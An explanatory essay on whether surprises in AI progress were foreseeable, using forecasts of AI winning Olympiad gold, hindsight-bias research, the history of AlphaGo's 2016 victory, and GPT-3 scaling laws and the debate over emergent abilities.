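# Surprises in AI progress: what public evidence foreshadowed them and why it was discounted

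## What counts as a surprise, and when was it foreseeable?

A surprise in AI progress is an advance, failure or incident that some identifiable person or group had thought unlikely or had visibly not prepared for. AI companies, AI forecasters and governments have all been surprised since 2016. Afterwards, people usually argue about whether anyone should have seen it coming, and these arguments tend to go badly because most people rely on memory.

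In 2022 the organisers of a forecasting tournament asked participants when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts in the field gave an 8.6% chance of this happening by 2025. Superforecasters, people chosen for their unusually accurate record in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave it 2.3%. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025.

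### Surprising to whom?

Other people had made different forecasts. Early in 2022, before the tournament opened, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of gold by 2025 at 8% in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, said at least 16%, and a reader in the comments said 30%. Someone also opened a play-money prediction market on the question, where the price of a bet serves as a probability. The price stood at 58% until one commenter bet it down to 40%. Whether the Olympiad result was a surprise therefore depends on whose forecast is meant and when it was made. It was a surprise to the superforecasters, but barely one by that market's prices.

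Whether a surprise was foreseeable depends on the date, because the evidence changed over time. A public signal is dated evidence that an outsider could have found before the event and that made the event look more likely. Several existed by the summer of 2025. Shortly before that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the research group Epoch AI published *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, which warned that the baseline was already high and pointed to Google's AlphaProof system. A private signal is evidence that exists before the event only inside a company, a government or a closed briefing. OpenAI's winning entry was an experimental model that the company did not plan to release for months, according to the announcement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Any practice scores that OpenAI's staff had seen were a private signal, and nobody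 can fairly blame an outsider for missing them.

The definition of surprise covers a lack of preparation as well as low forecast probabilities, because organisations often publish no forecast and outsiders can then see only whether they prepared. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) excerpts a foreword in which the economist Thomas Schelling described this kind of surprise. His list includes dangers that occur to no one, dangers that "everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of", procrastination, and decisions delayed by internal disagreement. By his standard, an organisation can be surprised even if one of its employees predicted the event exactly.

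A post-mortem examines, after an event, what happened, what people knew beforehand and why they did not act on it. The Forecasting Research Institute's review of its own tournament does the first part well because it compares recorded forecasts with outcomes. Working out why people did not act on what they knew is harder, particularly for anyone who already knows the outcome.

### Measuring surprise

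A standard measure of how surprised a forecaster should be is −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability they gave to what happened. An event they put at 50% carries one bit of surprise when it happens, an event at 25% carries two, and each further halving of the probability adds one more.

The superforecasters' probability of 0.023 gives a surprise of −log₂(0.023) = 5.4 bits, between that of five and six heads in a row from a fair coin. The domain experts' probability of 0.086 gives 3.5 bits. The wording of the questions varied slightly between forecasts, so small gaps in the table below aren't meaningful.

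| Who | When | Probability of gold by 2025 | Surprise when it happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | mid-2022 | 2.3% | 5.4 bits | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Paul Christiano | early 2022 | 8% | 3.6 bits | Christiano |
| Domain experts | mid-2022 | 8.6% | 3.5 bits | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | early 2022 | 16% | 2.6 bits | Christiano |
| A commenter | early 2022 | 30% | 1.7 bits | Christiano |
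| Play-money market, after one large bet | early 2022 | 40% | 1.3 bits | Christiano |

Measuring surprise in bits also shows how much one result should change our trust in a forecaster. Christiano calculated this before the outcome was known: if an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit relative to him, and if none did, he would gain about an eighth of a bit relative to Yudkowsky. The first figure is log₂(16/8), from the percentages they gave to a gold medal, and the second is log₂(92/84), from those they gave to no gold medal. This asymmetry is correct, because someone who calls an event very unlikely should gain almost no credit each time it doesn't happen and lose a lot when it does.

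The same calculation for the tournament puts the experts 1.9 bits ahead of the superforecasters, so the result favours the experts' probabilities by a factor of 3.7. This is real but weak evidence. If each group gave the same odds as before to about twenty other events, and none of them happened, the experts' lead would disappear.

### Why one miss proves little

Even good forecasters will sometimes give a low probability to something that happens. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 38 independent events a 2.3% chance. There is still a 59% chance that at least one of them will happen, and an article about only that event can make the forecaster look wrong.

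Calibration separates a bad forecaster from an unlucky one. A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A single event can't show this, so forecasting tournaments score people over many questions, usually with the Brier score. In its simplest form, this is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all questions, so lower is better. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives a score of 0.146 for the pooled forecasts of superforecasters, against 0.195 for those of ordinary forecasters. It also cautions that superforecasters are about 1.5% of a group who volunteered, and that tournament questions are far tidier than most real decisions.

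By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's review, 38 questions from the 2022 tournament had resolved. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate across all of them, which covered energy and weapons as well as AI. On four AI questions, however, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, while the experts gave 24.6%. The Olympiad alone would be a poor reason to think less of the superforecasters, and the four misses together are a better one. They are still weaker evidence than four independent misses, because one mistake about how fast language models would improve could have produced them all.

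Choosing which forecast to remember can mislead in the same way. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median forecasts with outcomes on five tests. The medians were about right on two, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. A history of that year based on Cybench alone would make the forecasters look worse than they were overall. Hardly any forecasts can be checked against outcomes on the questions people most want answered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

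### What knowing the outcome does to judgement

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once it is known. Fischhoff reports three of the classic experiments on it in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003).

In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence stating the "true" outcome, which was different for each group, so three of the four were told something false. Students who read only the passage gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%. Those told that the British won said that, on the evidence of the passage, a British victory had been 57.2% likely. The corresponding figures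 for a Gurkha victory were 21.3% and 38.4%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons over several events, and in every one the students told the outcome gave it a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Being told an outcome roughly doubled its odds. The effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed less likely, which is a problem for anyone who studies surprises.

The students also rated how much each sentence of the passage mattered. Believing that the British had won led students to give more weight to a sentence saying that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". They rated it 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among students who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 among those who knew no outcome.

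Asking people to set the outcome aside did not remove this effect. In the second experiment, Fischhoff told students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without it. Their answers were still 9.2 points too high. In the third, he asked students who knew the outcome to guess what students who didn't know it had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. In a related study, people forecast the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union and were later asked to recall their forecasts. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had.

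Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues found the effect again in 2021 when they repeated the second experiment with 890 participants. The other two attempts failed, and one of them, from 2025, concluded that the original replicates poorly. We therefore can't assume that the effect is always 10.8 points, but even a modest effect would matter in practice. If hindsight doubled the odds behind the superforecasters' 2.3%, they would honestly remember having said about 4.5%, which would remove nearly one of their 5.4 bits of surprise.

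### Signals and noise

Fischhoff took much of the idea from the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's military history of the Japanese attack on the American fleet in December 1941, which he credits in *Hindsight bias*, his later account of the research. In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) asked how the fleet could have been so unready when American intelligence could read secret Japanese codes and had many warnings. That question had produced two decades of accusations.

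Her answer was that the warnings were mixed in with many other reports that pointed elsewhere or nowhere. She called the warnings signals and the other reports noise. In a passage that Fischhoff quotes, she wrote that "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear", but that beforehand it is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". An investigator who works backwards from the attack picks out the reports that fit, without having to sort through all the others as an officer in 1941 would have.

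How informative a warning is depends on how often similar warnings came to nothing. Suppose one kind of warning appears before 80% of attacks, but also in 40% of the months when no attack follows. Seeing it only doubles the odds of an attack, so a 2% chance becomes about 4%. An officer who saw it and still thought an attack improbable would have reasoned correctly, even if the warning was genuine and the attack came. A review that covers only successes and disasters will miss the false alarms needed to judge how informative the warning was.

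Wohlstetter concluded that plans have to work without certainty, not that the noise around every signal excuses everyone. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article from the US Army War College, applies this to present-day planning. It argues that commanders should make plans that ambiguous warning can trigger, because unambiguous warning may never arrive. Organisations can therefore be judged on how they prepared for an event as well as on whether they predicted it. A government or a company may have been right to think an event unlikely but still wrong to do nothing about it. For example, a 4% chance of an attack on the fleet is too low to justify predicting one, but it is a very good reason to send out patrols.

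### Rules for judging a case

The written record is the best protection against hindsight, so only evidence dated before the event counts. When the question is what a particular forecaster should have known, the cut-off moves back to the date of the forecast. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. In April 2024, a paper reported a program that solved 27 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, slightly more than the average gold medallist. Someone who still dismissed the idea of an AI winning Olympiad gold in June 2025 can fairly be faulted for discounting that paper, but the superforecasters can't, because they made their forecasts before it was published.

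Forecasters' reasons need recording along with their numbers, because a good number can come from a bad argument. In Christiano's thread, the commenter who said 30%, a better forecast than either of the two main participants gave, explained it as "just an intuition" that the task would prove easier than most people thought. Another commenter, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, argued in much more detail that a specialised program could solve olympiad geometry problems with brute-force algebra, and that recent progress in AI coding suggested the easier combinatorics problems would be solved by 2024. This was a careful argument for taking gold seriously, but the medal came by a different method, from large language models, the general text-trained systems behind chatbots. Christiano described his own 8% as an intuition about a field he had never worked in, with almost no trend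 to extrapolate. If his forecast was an error, it was a different kind of error from ignoring a known trend.

Finally, whether the signals showed what would happen, when it would happen and how large it would be should be judged separately. In early 2022 it was fairly clear what was coming, since researchers were openly working on Olympiad problems and people were betting on the result, but the timing was not clear. As for size, Christiano said that a silver or bronze medal would not have surprised him, and put the combined probability of the two at perhaps 20%. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the winning models solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve. Christiano's 8% forecast would have looked well judged if one of the five had been harder.

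Most public evidence about timing and size comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Benchmarks make progress visible and comparable, but they become less useful over time. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best systems score too close to the top for the test to distinguish them, and that test questions leak into the data companies use to train their models. A high score also doesn't show what a system can do outside the test.

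The time horizon is an attempt to fix that last problem. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed it on behalf of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has an AI system try the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the AI's success rate to the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives a success rate of 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always solved roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed another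 third, and sometimes solved the rest.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the update's main figures as a horizon of about one working week and a doubling time of 3.6 months. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

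One forecast of time horizons shows why kind, timing and size need separate verdicts. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives her January 2026 forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March she thought this much too conservative, because a new model had already measured about 12 hours, though with an uncertainty range from 5 to 66. The November figure of a working week, or around 40 hours, was near the top of her range with a month of the year still to go. She was right about the kind of progress but expected it too late. It is harder to say how far off she was on size, since METR had by then added much longer tasks to its test, which may explain part of the difference.

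## Was AlphaGo's win in 2016 foreseeable?

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional who was arguably the best player of the previous decade. AlphaGo won four games to one (Janjevic, 2016, *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*).

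A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but Go was much harder for computers. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), the DeepMind paper that introduced AlphaGo, puts the number of legal moves in a typical position at about 35 in chess and 250 in Go. A game of Go lasts about 150 moves, which allows roughly 10³⁶⁰ sequences of play. A chess program can also get a decent idea of who is ahead by counting pieces, but there is no similar shortcut in Go.

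### Who expected Go to hold out

The most quoted forecast came from Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs. Early in 2014, Crazy Stone beat the Japanese professional Norimoto Yoda with a four-stone head start. Coulom told *Wired* in May 2014 that machines would need about ten more years to beat the best players without a head start. Many Go players agreed with him. Toby Manning of the British Go Association, who refereed AlphaGo's first match against a professional, recalled in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* that the general feeling had been "another 10 years or so".

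Other people expected the win sooner. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in playing strength and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was one year too early. Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a form of poker, said in early 2015 that it would take five years at most. Both forecasts appear in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay that the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage published on 28 February 2016, between AlphaGo's first professional match and the one against Lee. Bowling's forecast deserves less weight because it comes from a conversation that Brundage recalled after the news had broken, and hindsight bias could have affected his memory. Brundage also knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion, so the claim that experts expected another decade rests on a few quotations.

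One numerical forecast survives. On 22 December 2015 the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question, Adrian (2015), *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), the forecast stood at 30% until late January and then rose to 90%. It rose because DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. They had played in October, two months before the question opened, so the best evidence was private until January.

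### What the public could see

From 2006 the strongest Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a move, such a program simulates the rest of the game many times with quick, partly random moves. It estimates the move's value as the share of these simulated games, called rollouts, that it wins. It then runs more rollouts on the moves that look best, searching those more deeply. The method brought programs up to strong amateur level. Programs using it also beat professionals between 2007 and 2013, but CNRS News notes that these wins came on a small 9-by-9 board or with a handicap.

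Strong human players recognize a few promising moves at a glance and consider only those. In December 2014 two teams showed that neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, could do something similar. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, trained a network to predict the next move in games between strong players. It was right 41.1% of the time on professional games and 44.4% on games from an online server, up from previous bests of about 37% and 41%. Without looking ahead, the network won more than 85% of its games against GNU Go, an older program, and 12% to 14% against Fuego, which used tree search to look ahead.

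About ten days later, *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reported 55.2% accuracy. One of the team, a high-ranking amateur, scored about 52% on the same kind of test. Most of the team worked at Google, and they trained the network on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), chips well suited to neural networks. Larger networks played much better, with the smallest winning 3.4% of games against GNU Go and the largest 97.2%.

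The network was still weak by professional standards, and it lost 89% of its games to Pachi, a free program, when Pachi searched extensively. The result was important because the network might be combined with a search. The expert's move was among the network's top ten choices 94% of the time, so a search could consider only those ten and rarely miss it. For a program looking four moves ahead, considering ten moves at each step instead of 250 reduces the number of sequences from almost four billion to ten thousand. Maddison and colleagues built a first version of this combination, and it beat the network alone in 87% of games. Clark and Storkey called the same combination "the most obvious next step".

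The evidence also appeared outside technical journals. On 15 December 2014, *MIT Technology Review* covered Clark and Storkey's work at Edinburgh under a headline saying that neural networks looked set to thrash the best human players. The next day, American Go E-Journal reported the work to Go players in *Scottish Neural Network Takes Computer Go to Next Level*.

Facebook's program Darkforest came next. Anyone could play it online from 31 August 2015, and *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) described it. An improved version reached amateur 3 dan without any search. (Amateur dan ranks run from 1 to 7, above the beginner grades, and professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9.) By early 2016, a version with tree search had reached 5 dan, level with the best programs other than AlphaGo.

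AlphaGo used the same combination, with additions. After learning to predict human moves, its network played against earlier versions of itself and adjusted towards moves that led to wins. Silver and colleagues then had the improved network play 30 million new games against itself. They took one position from each game to train a value network, which looks at a position and estimates who will win. During a game, AlphaGo runs many simulations. At each position in a simulation it picks the move with the highest value of

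Q + c × P / (1 + N)

where Q is the average result of that move so far, P is the probability the prediction network gives it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant. A move that the network rates at 40% keeps its advantage over one rated at 1% until the search has tried it 39 times, if their results are equally good. After that, results count for more than first impressions. At the end of each line, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout. It finally plays the move it has tried most often.

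The next table compares the networks alone, without search. Its last column gives the share of games won against Pachi at a strong setting.

| Network | Public from | Expert moves predicted | Games won against Pachi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maddison and colleagues | December 2014 | 55% | 11% |
| Darkforest, improved version (Tian and Zhu) | late 2015, revised early 2016 | about 57% | 73% |
| AlphaGo after self-play (Silver and colleagues) | January 2016 | 57% before self-play | 85% |

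After 2014, prediction accuracy barely improved while playing strength rose sharply, so anyone who judged progress by accuracy would have missed most of it. Irpan (2016), writing the day after the January announcement, called AlphaGo "very impressive, but not surprising" and thought self-play was the most exciting part. Self-play seems to have mattered less than Irpan thought, because Facebook's two researchers got Darkforest most of the way from 11% to 85% without it.

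### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

Brundage argued that much of the apparent jump came from computing power. He cited DeepMind's own tests, which used Elo ratings, a scale on which a player 200 points ahead should win about three games in four. AlphaGo's rating rose from about 2,200 on one GPU to well over 3,000 on the largest cluster, which had 280 GPUs and 1,920 ordinary processors. He found no earlier program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors. He wrote that AlphaGo with a single GPU would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and its rival Zen. DeepMind had also put 15 to 20 people on the project, compared with one or two at Facebook. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the reported trend, but that it wasn't obviously ahead once the trend was adjusted for these resources.

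The adjustment is reasonable, but he probably took it too far. His comparison with Crazy Stone is unfair to AlphaGo, which had two seconds a move in the hardware tests, while Crazy Stone's rating came from games at about five seconds a move. Darkforest is a better comparison. It needed 44 GPUs to reach 5 dan, while AlphaGo rated in the low professional range on one machine with eight GPUs, although it had more CPUs. *Performance Trends in AI* (Constantin, 2017) pointed out that exponential growth in hardware had produced only roughly linear growth in AlphaGo's Elo, and that doing better would take new algorithms. Going from one GPU to 280 is about eight doublings, so each added roughly 100 points, less than half an amateur rank. Hardware therefore explains a good part of the jump, and better methods explain much of the rest.

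Brundage's argument is more useful for explaining the bad forecasts. Tiny teams with modest computers had produced the old rate of progress, mostly by adjusting their programs' rollouts. Coulom expected programs to close a four-stone gap in ten years, which meant gaining less than half a stone a year. That was a sensible guess in May 2014, because the trend Yamashita had used had slowed since 2011, earlier move predictors had been poor players, and many researchers thought no program could learn to evaluate a Go position. Coulom also spoke seven months before the two papers appeared. Repeating his figure in 2015 was much harder to defend, because Google had by then published a new method that improved with size and had shown it was willing to spend money on that method.

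### Why most players still backed Lee

Even after the January paper, Lee predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. CTV News' *Human champion confident of beating computer in ancient Chinese game* reported that he thought AlphaGo had not had enough time to improve since October. Ke Jie of China, then the world number one, predicted the same scores, according to Asia Pacific Memo. Of the 113 votes in an online poll of Go players (Uberdude, 2016, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win*), 71% were for Lee and 20% for AlphaGo.

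They were right about the program that had played in October. Fan Hui was a 2-dan professional and Lee a 9-dan. One forum member cited a ratings site that gave Fan a 3% chance in a game against Lee, which corresponds to a gap of about 600 Elo points. Another read DeepMind's chart as placing AlphaGo about 250 points above Fan. If both figures are right, the October version was about 350 points weaker than Lee and would have won about 12% of games against him and slightly over 1% of five-game matches. These estimates are rough because they combine two different rating systems.

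So the forecast depended almost entirely on how much AlphaGo had improved in five months. On Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, one superforecaster put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 1%, then raised it to between 5% and 10% to allow for improvement. He noted that chess programs had taken nine years to go from first beating an international master to beating the world champion. He also trusted the Go professional Myungwan Kim, who had found typical computer weaknesses in the October games and thought that a program playing mostly against itself would stop improving.

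Public evidence suggested a faster rate. Uberdude pointed out that AlphaGo had apparently been about 3 dan in February 2015, going by someone's account of a talk, and was perhaps 8 dan by October, a gain of five ranks in eight months. A gap of 350 points is about one and a half ranks, so at half that pace AlphaGo could have drawn level with Lee by March. Another forecaster on Good Judgment Open asked why DeepMind would choose such an early date and offer a million-dollar prize if it expected to lose. The superforecaster replied that he didn't want to read too much into the company's actions. He should have given them more weight, because DeepMind's staff, unlike outsiders, knew how strong the current version was.

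Forecasters then overcorrected. After Lee lost the first two games, respondents to Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining* gave him a 25% chance, but he won the fourth game.

### Kind, timing and size

From December 2014, people could have foreseen that a program using both move prediction and search would eventually beat the best Go players. Two teams had published the main components, one had combined them in a working program, and both expected larger networks to do better. AlphaGo's value network was new, but people could have made this forecast without anticipating it.

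The timing was only partly foreseeable. A careful reader in 2015 could have expected the win within about five years, as Bowling did, but had no good reason to pick March 2016. Outsiders had about six weeks' notice because DeepMind kept quiet about the October match.

Public evidence was weakest on how large AlphaGo's advance would be. In January 2016, the best programs that outsiders could test still played at the level of strong amateurs, and AlphaGo's published games were well below Lee Sedol's standard. Giving AlphaGo a 5% chance was too low, considering how fast it had been improving, but treating its win as nearly certain would also have been wrong. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, knew how strong Lee Sedol was and had heard more than most about AlphaGo. She gave each side a 50% chance, which was about as good a forecast as anyone outside DeepMind could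 have made.

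## Why did GPT-3 and ChatGPT surprise people?

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, surprised many researchers with what it could do after being trained only to continue text. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, was a modest technical step beyond models that developers could already pay to use, but it attracted far more people than OpenAI had expected.

GPT-3 and ChatGPT are large language models. Such a model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reported that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any comparable earlier model.

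### The trend that was public before GPT-3

Developers measure a language model by its loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This is the same measure of surprise used above for forecasters, but with natural logarithms. A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss, or another measure of error, to the amount of data or computing power, or the number of parameters.

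Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu published strong evidence for such laws more than two years before GPT-3. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained models on growing portions of a dataset, each about twice the size of the last. In translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, the error followed a power law,

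error = α × m^β

where m is the amount of training data and α and β are constants for the task. The exponent β was usually between −0.07 and −0.35. For translation it was about −0.128, so doubling the data cut the error by about 8.5%, and halving the error took about 225 times as much data. Better model designs lowered the error but did not change the exponent. Baidu's team concluded that collecting more data and computing power was a less risky way to make progress than waiting for a clever new design. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) listed several other studies, from 2015 onwards, that had found power laws for training data.

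In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave much more precise laws for the type of model that became GPT-3. Most of the team worked at OpenAI. For a model with N parameters and plenty of data and training, they found

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where L is the loss. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The table applies the formula to three sizes. Its last column is e^−L, a kind of average (the geometric mean) of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct next token.

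| Parameters | Loss from the formula | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion (largest model Kaplan and colleagues tested) | 2.30 | 10% |
| 17 billion (largest comparable model before GPT-3) | 1.92 | 15% |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 1.60 | 20% |

These losses are only illustrative, because OpenAI did not train GPT-3 for as long as the formula assumes. Brown and colleagues followed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who had found that it was more efficient to train a very large model and stop early. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only about 1.9 times as much data.

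GPT-3 and its smaller versions extended the trend by a factor of 100 in computing power, and the loss stayed very close to the power law. This was a real test, because Kaplan and colleagues had calculated that their formulas would start to contradict each other at about a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and GPT-3 was within that range. Anyone who took the January paper seriously could have predicted how well a model of this size would predict text, but not what it would be able to do.

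### What the loss left out

Until 2020, researchers usually adapted a language model to each new task by training it further on thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues instead used few-shot prompting: they put a few dozen examples in GPT-3's prompt, the text it had to continue, and left its parameters unchanged. GPT-3 answered 71% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, slightly better than the best system with task-specific training. It also did arithmetic and unscrambled words. In 2019, its predecessor GPT-2 had shown hints that a model could do tasks without task-specific training, but it scored only 4% on another question-answering test where GPT-3 reached 30%.

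Some researchers had doubted that larger models would get this far. In April 2020, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) argued in *Experience Grounds Language* that successful communication depends on shared experience of the world, which a system can't get from text alone. They also doubted scaling because doubling the size of the best model had improved its score by only 1.5% on LAMBADA, a test where the system must supply the last word of a passage. They concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". Brown and colleagues quoted this argument a month later.

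GPT-3 raised the LAMBADA record from 68% to 76% without examples in the prompt and to 86% with them, so more than half of the gain came from adding examples. The examples made clear that the answer had to be a single word that ended the passage. With them, even a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters beat the previous record holder, which had 17 billion. The slow progress that Bisk and colleagues saw was partly due to a flaw in how people had used the test. LAMBADA was therefore poor evidence for their wider argument about experience, though that argument may still be right.

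OpenAI's own researchers also misjudged what scaling could do. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design or training method was the cause, and suggested building a different kind of large model. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model of the same general design as GPT-3, later scored well above chance.

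The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and any one skill affects only a tiny part of it, so a model could learn to add without much change in the average. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a particular day. Its best example was adding three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, the version with 13 billion 8% of the time, and the full model 80% of the time. Kaplan and colleagues had warned in January 2020 that smooth improvements in loss might hide changes like this, but they could not predict which abilities would appear.

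### Did abilities really appear suddenly?

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They collected dozens of examples and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. They also acknowledged that a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer can hide gradual improvement.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this flaw their main explanation. Suppose a model must produce an L-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p^L. The table shows the results for five digits.

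| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of correct digits | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 60% | 3.0 | 8% |
| 70% | 3.5 | 17% |
| 80% | 4.0 | 33% |
| 90% | 4.5 | 59% |

The second column rises steadily, but the third stays low and then rises sharply. The same calculation makes GPT-3's improvement at addition look less sudden. If we treat every answer as three independent digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% accuracy per digit, which is still fast progress.

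Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the GPT-3 family. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, most of the sudden jumps in arithmetic became gradual improvements. When they used many more test questions, even the smaller models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

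Partial credit isn't always a sensible way to measure an ability, however. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724. Only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. People who use a model for arithmetic mostly care about when it starts getting whole answers right, and that can still happen quickly.

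Some jumps also remain when the scoring rule changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training and scored them on the probability they gave to the correct answer, which changes continuously. On two large multiple-choice tests, performance still stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level, then improved quickly.

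Chance may explain why researchers found both smooth and sudden progress. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of the same models, each from different random starting parameters. At some sizes, the copies split into those that had learned the task and those that had not. The probability of learning it rose smoothly with model size. A researcher who trains only one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump even though the probability of success rises gradually.

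Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found a likely mechanism for abrupt gains in skill. They studied ten training runs at each of five model sizes. Skills such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared abruptly and at different times in different runs, though earlier on average in larger models. Each skill appeared when the model learned where in the earlier text to look for the information it needed. Copying this attention pattern into a version of the model saved just before the jump gave that version most of the skill. Their largest model had 410 million parameters, and GPT-3 had over 400 times as many, so this mechanism may not explain all such gains in large models.

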